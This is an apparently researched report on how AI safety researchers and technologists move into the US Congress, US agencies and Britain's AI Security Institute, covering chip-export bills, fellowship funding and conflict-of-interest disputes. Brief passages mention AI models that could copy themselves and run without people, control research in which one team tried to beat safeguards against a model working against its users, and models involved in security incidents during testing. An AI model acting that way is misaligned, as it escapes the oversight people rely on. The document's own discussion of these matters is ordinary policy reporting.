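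Under the GAIN AI Act, if a Chinese company ordered 10,000 chips from Nvidia, an American cloud company or university could buy them first, and the sale to China could go ahead only if none did. When chips are scarce, that might almost never happen, so the Act could work much like a ban. In late 2024, customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*.

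Microsoft, a very large buyer of chips, supported the bill. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports that Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that it would restrict even chips that pose no threat to national security, the kind of problem that careful technical drafting can sometimes fix. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) raised a deeper objection, arguing that the restrictions would speed up China's own efforts and stop American chipmakers from getting a fair price.

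Banks had ample reason to propose the bill without prompting from a fellow. He presented it as a way to put American companies first and compete with China, both popular causes in his party. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, and American Compass, a conservative economic think tank, publicly wrote to the Senate asking it to keep the measure. The separate version Banks introduced had Schumer, Warren and three other senators as original cosponsors, according to his office's *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025). The fellow might have helped with the wording, but the bill's support in the Senate is easy to explain without that help.

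### How the bill failed

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. It was in a package of amendments put together by Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Such packages are supposed to contain only uncontroversial items, but David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had been urging Republican senators since September to drop the act, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips to dominate the world market, and the act conflicted with its recent deals on sales to China.

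The House had passed a defence bill without a similar measure, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. White House officials asked Congress in November to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). By 3 December the negotiators had left it out, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described as a massive win for Nvidia. The Senate approved the final defence bill on 17 December, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

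Banks later claimed a partial success. In January 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule on exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. In *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race* (2026), his office quotes him as saying that the rule included much of the GAIN AI Act. As the bill's sponsor, he had an incentive to describe its defeat this way. The rule also accompanied a decision to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s. By May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to buyers in China, although Lau and colleagues note that none had shipped by then.

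### The chip export bills of 2026

Congress returned to the subject with the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. As originally drafted, that version required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, which would give Congress time to block them by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

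Banks introduced a Senate version in the spring with three Democratic and two Republican cosponsors, and in July he got it into the Senate's defence bill. According to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the measure would extend President Trump's ban on exports of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. For less advanced chips, Commerce would first have to certify that the exports would not reduce American supply. The House again passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, so the measure was at the stage where the GAIN AI Act had failed.

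The politics were different this time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board, amid questions about how Chinese companies were getting the firm's chips. House leaders of both parties supported adding export controls to the final bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave three bills the last approval they needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

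- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Lau and colleagues had described a draft with a permanent ban a few days earlier.
- The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way of tracking exported chips, or of monitoring stocks of them, so that buyers could not quietly pass them on to China.
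- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. The United States would first negotiate with its allies, then apply the controls to foreign companies itself.

None of these was law in early December 2026 because Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, which it has passed every year for half a century.

Eastland's account of the three bills mentions no fellows, but fellows and former fellows worked on export controls in the committees concerned. One Horizon fellow had supported export controls at House Foreign Affairs, according to the Examiner. Georgetown's McCourt School (2025) similarly describes Zeena Nisar, a molecular biologist who held a technology policy fellowship with the committee. Rahul Hebbar of TechCongress worked on export controls for the committee's Republican majority in 2025. According to TechCongress' *From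 Fellows to Staffers* (2025), the committee had hired him by December to handle export controls on emerging technology, among other subjects. Akash Wasil, another TechCongress fellow, covered AI, semiconductors and export controls for the House committee on competition with China.

Hebbar was therefore probably on the Foreign Affairs staff when the committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act. This is a closer connection than in Banks's case, because Hebbar had both a permanent job and the relevant portfolio, but it is not evidence that he drafted the bill or changed anyone's vote.

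### Fellows in federal agencies

Agencies carry out the laws Congress passes. A fellow in an agency may help write a regulation, test an AI model, or advise officials who negotiate with companies and other governments.

Lisa Einstein had the most prominent later career of Horizon's first agency fellows. She joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2022, after studying AI and cyber policy at Stanford. CISA defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services protect theirs. It made her its first chief AI officer in August 2024. The fellowship gave Einstein a way into the agency, but she might have found another, since she had already led a research team on disruptive technologies for H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser.

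Another Horizon fellow, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports with both civilian and military uses. He researched whether export controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology, such as someone using a model to help make a pathogen. The Washington Examiner took this description from Horizon's own profile of him and adds that he received an offer to stay in government. This is perhaps the agency placement most clearly connected to catastrophic risk, but the profile doesn't attribute any export rule to him.

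Jess Rogers, a lawyer who specialised in stopping the spread of weapons, joined the Defense Department's office of the under secretary for policy in 2022 as a biosecurity fellow. Horizon's call, published by Binghamton University, also lists the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, as past hosts. Little public information is available about what the fellows at State did. The department's work on AI includes coordinating with allies and negotiating technical standards.

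TechCongress also has fellows in agencies, called AI Security Fellows, although its main programme serves only Congress. One of them, Trishala Chaudhary, went to the Energy Department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, where she led projects that used AI for national security and scientific research.

Several others went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Ben Edelman, who has a doctorate in computer science from Harvard, leads its team on the security of AI agents. Jason Liang evaluates AI systems for national security risks, and Kweku Kwegyir-Aggrey studies how to measure what large models can do. Their work is much closer to technical AI safety research than a congressional aide's work is. As a team leader, Edelman also has more direct responsibility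 than a fellow in a senator's office normally would.

### Rules, clearances and contracts

An agency can act on chip exports much faster than Congress can. To make a regulation, officials usually publish a proposal, collect comments and then issue a final text. They can sometimes issue an interim rule, which takes effect before they have finished considering comments. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese AI developers from getting round the export controls by renting chips in overseas data centres. It took effect three days later. Congress had spent most of the year working on bills about the same problem.

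A fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may work more directly on binding legal text than a fellow who works for a senator. But Congress decides what powers the agency has, lawyers and other departments review its drafts, and political appointees make the final decision. The next administration can also rewrite the rule.

Security clearances make agency placements slower and open to fewer people. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship requires American citizenship and prefers applicants who have held a clearance. According to *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026), several of the possible hosts need cleared staff, and someone who has held a clearance before can start much sooner.

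An AI safety researcher without American citizenship therefore cannot join this scheme. Some fellows work elsewhere before they enter government. Brian O'Neil, a biosecurity specialist, was to start his executive branch fellowship at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*. This kind of arrangement gives an agency time to finish its checks while the fellow starts learning about policy.

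Procurement, or government purchasing, has no real equivalent in a congressional office. The Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, can influence AI companies because it buys so much from them. Through its contracts, it can require tests or security measures that no law requires. In mid-2026 the White House told the department to change its buying process to adopt the newest models faster, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Faster purchases leave officials less time to find problems, so they need people who can tell quickly whether a model does what the seller promises.

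### Cuts and new openings since 2025

On 19 February 2025, the second Trump administration announced an order ending the Presidential Management Fellows programme, one of the main public routes into federal work. The programme had recruited people with advanced degrees since the 1970s and was due to name its finalists that week. Jenn Kauffman, a semifinalist with a background in public health, told Fortune in *Young people say they feel crushed after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025) that she had worked hard and wanted to see it through. The fellows were government employees, so the programme did not depend on a private donor.

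Layoffs also reduced the number of people in government. CISA lost about a third of its staff in the year before mid-2026 and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, had recently lost some of the people who worked on AI.

Cuts on this scale make a fellow more useful to an agency but leave the fellow with fewer experienced colleagues to learn from. An office that has just laid people off may also find it harder to hire the fellow permanently. Fewer fellows may therefore come for a year and then rise within the agency, as Einstein did.

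Meanwhile the government was taking on more AI work. In mid-2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI security and a separate national security memorandum. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for working with AI companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were powerful enough to fall under a voluntary testing scheme, using a classified test that CISA would help build. CAISI had only a consulting role, despite its experience testing models.

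The official response to the staff shortage included Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management launched in 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies for limited terms. The executive order directed the office to use Tech Force to hire more cybersecurity specialists. The memorandum also called for a reserve of vetted AI experts from outside government for agencies to bring in when needed. If these programs grow, agencies will have public alternatives to privately funded fellows.

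Horizon responded with the Rapid Response Fellowship, which pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, at least $40,000 above the standard salary in its regular programme. Senior fellows start at $250,000. Horizon also has another fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science. As a recruiter, Horizon has an interest in stressing how badly agencies need people, but CISA's losses and the new government hiring schemes both support its account.

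Speed matters because responsibility for AI has moved quickly between departments. According to Horizon, the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before the order gave it a leading role. A different department might have that role by the time a regular Horizon fellow starts work.

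## How the British government brought in AI safety researchers

Outside experts in Britain have gone into government departments, usually at public expense, because ministers and civil servants prepare most of the bills that pass. Government lawyers draft these bills on a department's instructions, and the government can usually pass them because it normally has a majority in the House of Commons. Committees of MPs question ministers and publish reports, but they don't write bills as US congressional committees do. An AI researcher who wants to influence British law therefore has little reason to join a legislator's office.

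Many of the researchers joined what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It began in 2023 as a taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), became the AI Safety Institute that November, and took its present name in February 2025.

### Routes into a department

The taskforce hired researchers directly, apparently for limited terms. It had just been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce when its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, described the first recruits in a September 2023 progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and three American AI safety groups: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

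Other people came on secondment or kept a university post. These arrangements suit academics, who might not give up a permanent job for a new organisation with an uncertain future. They also let the taskforce get help quickly before Britain hosted the international AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

Ministers can also appoint an expert as a personal adviser. Nitarshan Rajkumar paused his doctorate in April 2023 to work for Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary. The taskforce also had a board of part-time advisers. Three of its first seven members worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Another member was Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

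DSIT's own fellowships offered outside experts a year-long secondment. The department wanted 25 experts to help with the Labour government's Plan for Change, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The scheme seems to have sought technical expertise in general, so it was a less obvious route for AI safety researchers than the institute. Andy Burnham abolished the department when he became prime minister in July 2026, so the fellowships' future is unclear.

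| Person | Earlier or continuing post | Government role | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral student | Adviser to the technology secretary | Paused his doctorate |
| Yarin Gal | Oxford associate professor | Research director of the taskforce | Kept his Oxford post |
| David Krueger | Cambridge assistant professor | Helped plan the taskforce's research | Consultative role before the summit |
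| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit | Tests of AI's effects on society | Secondment |
| Geoffrey Irving | Team leader at OpenAI, then DeepMind | Chief scientist of the institute | Government job |
| Jade Leung | Head of OpenAI's governance team | Chief technology officer of the institute and adviser to the prime minister | Full time until September 2026 |

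### From one researcher to more than a hundred

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, Rajkumar was the only person researching the most advanced AI models in a department of about 1,500 civil servants, and he had three years' experience in the field. By September, the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience. By the end of October, the team had tripled in size and its combined experience had reached 150 years, according to Hogarth (2023).

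The later headcounts are more useful than combined experience, which can make a small team look impressive. Ten people with five years each would account for the September figure. The team had over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. By June 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. "Technical staff" may include engineers whom the earlier count left out, but the growth is still large.

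In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Career officials ran the organisation alongside the researchers. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's first director, came from the prime minister's private office and had earlier led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth thought hiring good civil servants had mattered as much as hiring the technical people. Researchers who had never worked in government needed colleagues who knew how to get a contract signed or a paper to a minister.

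### Pay and eligibility

The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its second progress report that its hardest challenge so far had been persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay in machine learning had risen enormously, and the AI companies also offered prestige and better opportunities to learn.

Civil service jobs normally have a salary range set by grade. The AI Security Institute is exempt from the usual limits, and the exemption seems to work through an allowance. The institute tells applicants that the total package in its technical job adverts consists of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The base salary presumably follows the civil service scale, while the allowance brings the total closer to what a company would pay. People in policy and operations jobs probably earn ordinary civil service salaries, so colleagues on the same project may have very different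 pay.

Unlike Horizon fellows, the institute's researchers get this extra money from the government. This costs taxpayers more, but the researchers don't need a private sponsor.

Some recruits had reasons to come besides the allowance. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that he had worked in AI for ten years, including leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, before he took his first government job. He argues that coordination is important and doesn't get enough resources.

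The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, whereas Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship accepts only American citizens. The institute's other jobs require Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or another qualifying connection to Britain.

Security vetting limits what some foreign recruits can do. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a researcher who has just moved from California might have to wait years to work on the most sensitive material.

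### Departures and reorganisation

The institute does not appear to publish a turnover rate, so evidence about how long people stay comes from individual cases and press reports.

Leung's move in September 2026 was the most prominent. She stepped back for personal reasons as the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer, leaving two senior posts to fill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would stay at the institute as vice-chair, serve as security adviser to a new AI taskforce under the prime minister, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

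Some of the institute's staff have gone back to AI safety organisations. One of them, Wallich, had helped develop a course on advanced AI that reached more than 400 civil servants. He now runs the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, a programme that helps people enter AI safety research, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Although he has left government, civil servants who took the course may still use what they learned.

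Stress may be pushing other people out. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had gone on sick leave because of stress, and that a heavy schedule of testing unreleased models had hurt morale. This account comes from a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The reporting relied on unnamed sources and gave no resignation rate.

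The abolition of DSIT added to the uncertainty. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, the institute moved to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and Hogarth, who still chaired it, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise departments at random. Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that a new organisation takes 12 months to settle, which he called "an eternity in AI".

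The move also brought the institute, and some people who already knew its work, closer to the prime minister. In July 2026 the government launched the new AI taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, to put AI at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Ilott, the first director of the 2023 taskforce, then became head of the new one (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

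### What the researchers worked on

British researchers run tests and advise ministers, who make the decisions. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts to invest in AI safety. Hogarth was in a good position to know, but he was praising a colleague in a report meant to attract more recruits, and he didn't say which decisions Rajkumar had changed.

The taskforce's first job was to build tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Hogarth argued that a neutral body should do this because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had promised the government deep access to their models. The taskforce also brought in outside groups, including ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could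 copy themselves and operate without people.

The institute later did more research of its own. *Reflections on AISI*, an essay apparently by Irving, describes its early work on AI control, which looks for ways to limit the harm from a model that may be working against its users. No company had such safeguards when the work began, so one team of researchers simulated them and another tried to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started using systems that monitor their models to limit this kind of harm. The institute may have encouraged them, but the companies also had their own researchers working on the problem.

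The same essay's author left DeepMind expecting to give up technical research and advise policymakers, but came to value independent research and now plans to concentrate on alignment. A congressional fellow would find it much harder to change their job in this way, because a senator's office has no research team to join.

Advisers may also spend a lot of time on matters other than safety. When Leung stepped back, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building up the institute, but also with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and creating AI Growth Zones around Britain. Her background was in AI governance, but she worked for a prime minister who also wanted economic growth, and her work went beyond catastrophic risk.

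Ministers have also changed the institute's emphasis. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the Commons science committee in a letter that the institute's new name better reflected its focus on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Several of these had also worried the first taskforce, but fraud and child sexual abuse have little to do with a permanent loss of human control.

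### The letter to Burnham

In November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AI companies were using their models to help build the next ones, and this had brought systems that improve themselves without human involvement closer. The directors said they were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read this passage to MPs, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

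Burnham spoke on 30 November and had the institute publish the letter that afternoon. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on AI safety while Britain led the G20 in 2027. The institute was to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham asked companies to be open about the risks and offered them independent tests of their models, but did not announce a law requiring either.

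This is much better evidence of influence than a fellow's presence in a senator's office, because the advisers wrote down their conclusion and the prime minister quoted it when explaining his plans. But Burnham had also spoken that weekend to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and a cyber-attack that probably involved AI had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline. He might well have acted without the letter. It is also hard to tell how much any particular researcher contributed to it, since the directors wrote on behalf of the whole institute.

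### The criticism of 2023

Soon after the taskforce began hiring, British journalists were asking who these advisers were. Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* on 14 September 2023, a month before its investigation of Horizon in Washington. Clarke argued that people sympathetic to effective altruism had helped make catastrophic risk a higher priority for Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister. The government's AI policy paper in March had described such risks as "high impact, low probability", but by September Sunak had a taskforce and was planning a summit.

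Much of the connection described in the article was financial. Three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had received funds from donors linked to effective altruism, including $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy had also given $1 million to Krueger's research. Krueger, who described himself as "EA-adjacent", was one of Rajkumar's doctoral advisers.

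The taskforce's job advert appeared on the effective altruism movement's online forum. In June, Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit, told a conference of effective altruists that anyone who cared about AI safety should consider a job or secondment in government. He said most people in policy did not know the arguments about risk that his audience knew well.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, was arranging for its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, to spend one day a week at DSIT before the summit. The think tank had also worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI and people from AI companies and universities on a paper about regulating the most advanced models. The paper considered licensing for the most powerful ones, and the think tank presented it to Sunak's advisers and senior DSIT officials.

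Mhairi Aitken, an AI ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, thought attention to future catastrophes was distracting the government from harms such as bias and misuse of personal data. Jack Stilgoe of Responsible AI, a publicly funded research programme, worried that a narrow group could capture the taskforce. Luke Kemp, who was affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objected to secondments from organisations like his own. He said researchers could not be fair regulators or scholars if they were so closely tied to the bodies they wanted to regulate.

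The people and organisations concerned gave these answers:

- A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced its AI policy, and said that Clifford was not part of the core movement.
- Whittlestone said she shared the concern about companies dominating the discussion and had pushed for more independent experts at the summit.
- Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that many of the groups it funded supported strong regulation over the industry's objections.
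- Spokespeople for Whittlestone's think tank and the Cambridge centre said that both worked on near-term as well as long-term risks.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, agreed that the government had become more receptive but doubted that lobbying was the reason. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. Groups like his had made the same case for years, and he wasn't sure they had got any better at it.

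Clarke's reporting is good evidence that people with ties to effective altruism had access to the government and won some important roles, but weaker evidence that they dominated policy. National security officials held almost half the places on the taskforce's first advisory board. The heads of the AI companies also had the prime minister's attention. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei and Hassabis. These companies had their own links to effective altruism, which makes it harder to separate the movement's influence from the industry's.

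The article also described effective altruists as broadly wanting superintelligent AI "at all costs". That is hard to reconcile with its report that an organisation linked to the movement had just published a letter calling for a pause.

Spiked's opinion article *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023) was less restrained, declaring that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blaming money from Silicon Valley billionaires. A takeover by a few of Sunak's advisers is now a less convincing explanation, because two Labour prime ministers have kept the institute going since Sunak left office in 2024.

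### Rules on outside interests

Researchers employed by the government are subject to much the same rules as other civil servants. Departments normally have to appoint people on merit after an open competition, but they can make exceptions for some temporary jobs and secondments. Hogarth said that everyone the taskforce appointed would be subject to DSIT's usual conflict-of-interest policy while they worked there, and to the standard business appointment rules when they left.

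The business appointment rules cover officials who leave for outside jobs. Someone who has tested a company's model might want to work for that company, and hiring them could give it inside knowledge of the government's methods or a competitor's product. The rules can require former officials to get approval before taking a job, and approval may come with a waiting period or a ban on lobbying former colleagues.

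A British appointee is not paid by an outside organisation, but may own shares, have friends at a former employer or hope for a job with a company after leaving. A privately paid fellow in Congress has different possible conflicts of interest, including the outside salary. American limits on lobbying by former congressional staff apply mainly to highly paid employees, so they may not cover someone who was never on the congressional payroll.

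A secondment can create both kinds of conflict. Whittlestone would have spent most of the week at a think tank that was trying to influence the same policy she was helping the department with. Secondees' outside work also keeps their knowledge recent, so a department has to decide which papers they shouldn't see and which meetings they shouldn't attend.

Hogarth's appointment as chair raised a potential conflict of interest because he had already invested in Anthropic and in Conjecture, an AI safety company. An investor knows the industry well but could also profit from a decision that favoured one company over another.

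The issue returned in September 2026. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan about the potential conflict of interest in Clifford chairing ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. By then Clifford had been a government adviser, a public research funder and a senior figure in the industry. This combination was a more direct conflict than most of those in the 2023 article.

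Parliament can also question the officials who run the institute, but it may have to wait. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and received no definite reply for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away.

In 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, announced a fellowship funded by Meta, which develops its own AI models. In *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, Clark (2025) explained to Parliament that the Turing is separate from the AI Security Institute, whose job is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Meta was therefore not paying the AI Security Institute's testers through the fellowship. But a fellow who advised a department on which AI models to use would have an obvious conflict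 of interest if Meta's were among the choices, even if Meta's money came through the Turing.

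## The 2023 press reports and the dispute over conflicts of interest

In Washington, the argument about outside money intensified with two articles that Brendan Bordelon wrote for Politico in late 2023. The first, on 13 October, was about Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows. The second, on 3 December, was about technology companies that had helped pay for AI fellows from AAAS. A company that sells AI and a foundation that fears it have different reasons to pay for a congressional aide, although the two articles can easily be read as one story about Silicon Valley buying influence. A rule that keeps out one kind of money may therefore do nothing about the other.

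### The October report

In the first article, Bordelon traced the salaries of Horizon fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks to Open Philanthropy. Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Bordelon wrote that the fellows had close ties to a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this focus would draw Congress away from "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". Four days later, in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

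The network also had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, had been a contractor at OpenAI for a few months, and Senator Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from the company.

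The $30 million to OpenAI was a grant, so Open Philanthropy received no shares that could gain value if Congress favored the company. Karnofsky had a more direct conflict because his wife had co-founded Anthropic. Neither fact is evidence of what a particular fellow in a Senate office wanted. Zwetsloot added that former employees of the big AI companies are sometimes quite critical of them because of what they saw there.

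### The December report

The second group of fellows got part of their pay from companies that Congress was considering regulating. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had contributed to a "rapid response cohort" of six AI fellows sent to the Senate by AAAS. AAAS put the companies' share of the funding at roughly 35 per cent, or about the cost of two fellows. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals paid the rest. Horizon gave $150,000, which Zwetsloot described as "leftover general funds".

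The placements were already public. In early September the law firm Akin Gump had listed the six hosts in *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023): Senators Heinrich, Rounds, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and Ron Wyden, and the Senate Banking Committee. Heinrich and Rounds already had Horizon fellows, so each now had two people paid from outside the Senate.

The idea for the cohort came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. Over dinner in July 2023, Mundie pointed out to Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that its next class would not start until September 2024. Until then, Congress would be debating AI laws without any AAAS specialists. Parikh agreed to add some. Mundie then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies, and put in a "small amount" of his own money. He told Bordelon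 that he had acted entirely on his own initiative, and OpenAI confirmed that he had not been acting for the company.

According to Knowledgespeak, a publishing news service, AAAS gave applicants two weeks to apply and two more to leave their jobs and move to Washington. More than 130 people applied. Wagstaff, who became Kelly's AI adviser, had a panel interview on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on 30 August (Wagstaff 2026). Of the other five fellows, one had worked at Google and another at Microsoft and Meta. A third, Eoghan Stafford, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The group therefore included people from both large technology companies and the AI-risk field, the two backgrounds that worried Bordelon's critics.

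### Funders with a stake in the policy

Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to both arrangements. He asked people to imagine Bank of America or Chase paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Stretton argued that an aide has a conflict of interest if they help produce laws that benefit the company or industry paying them, whether directly or indirectly. He made the same charge against Horizon, and the Washington Examiner quoted him in 2025 as saying that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

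The bank comparison fits well for the companies that backed the AAAS cohort, because they sell AI or the chips it runs on, and a new law could cost them a great deal. It fits Open Philanthropy less well, because a charitable funder has beliefs about AI policy but no products to sell. Beliefs can also bias an aide, but Congress has long accepted fellows funded by foundations with policy views. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, for example, has views on health care and pays for health policy fellows on Capitol Hill.

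Horizon told the Examiner that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization" and that it takes no policy positions. The offices that took AAAS fellows made similar points. An aide to Wyden told Bordelon the senator set the direction of his office's technology work, and a spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who then chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to special interests.

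This addresses the concern that a funder will give a fellow instructions, but it is less reassuring about subtler influence. A senator's AI adviser decides which risks go into the memo, which experts to call and which options to leave out. Even when acting in good faith and under close supervision, an adviser can steer the senator towards the adviser's own priorities, and an office without other technical staff may not notice.

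Open Philanthropy at first had to approve any second term, so fellows hoping to renew also had a reason to keep the funder happy, even if nobody there ever asked for anything. Horizon later took over the programme, which put some distance between the funder and decisions about renewals.

Travis Moore of TechCongress compares a fellow with the help an office would otherwise get. When he was a House aide, nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions about a cybersecurity bill, so he went to a big technology company and felt "deeply uncomfortable" doing so. He argues that technologists on the staff are "firmer checks on special interests" because they can tell when a lobbyist is wrong. Independent help is even scarcer on AI because, as Transformer points out, many of the people who understand the technology best already work for the companies.

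Moore's argument justifies having technical staff but doesn't settle who should pay them. Wyden's aide thought Congress should. The aide called outside fellowships an "essential pathway" for the time being, but said more money for permanent experts would reduce the need for the fellowships.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its fellows

Horizon told the Examiner that it does not screen applicants for ideological alignment. Open Philanthropy came close to screening for it when it recruited the first class.

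Open Philanthropy announced the programme in 2021 on the effective altruism movement's online forum, in *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*. It wanted applicants with the right level of seniority, some expertise in technology, signs of suitability for policy work, and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the far future should be one of the main moral priorities of our time, and a common reason for working on catastrophic AI risk. Applicants also had to explain how their plans fitted Open Philanthropy's goals.

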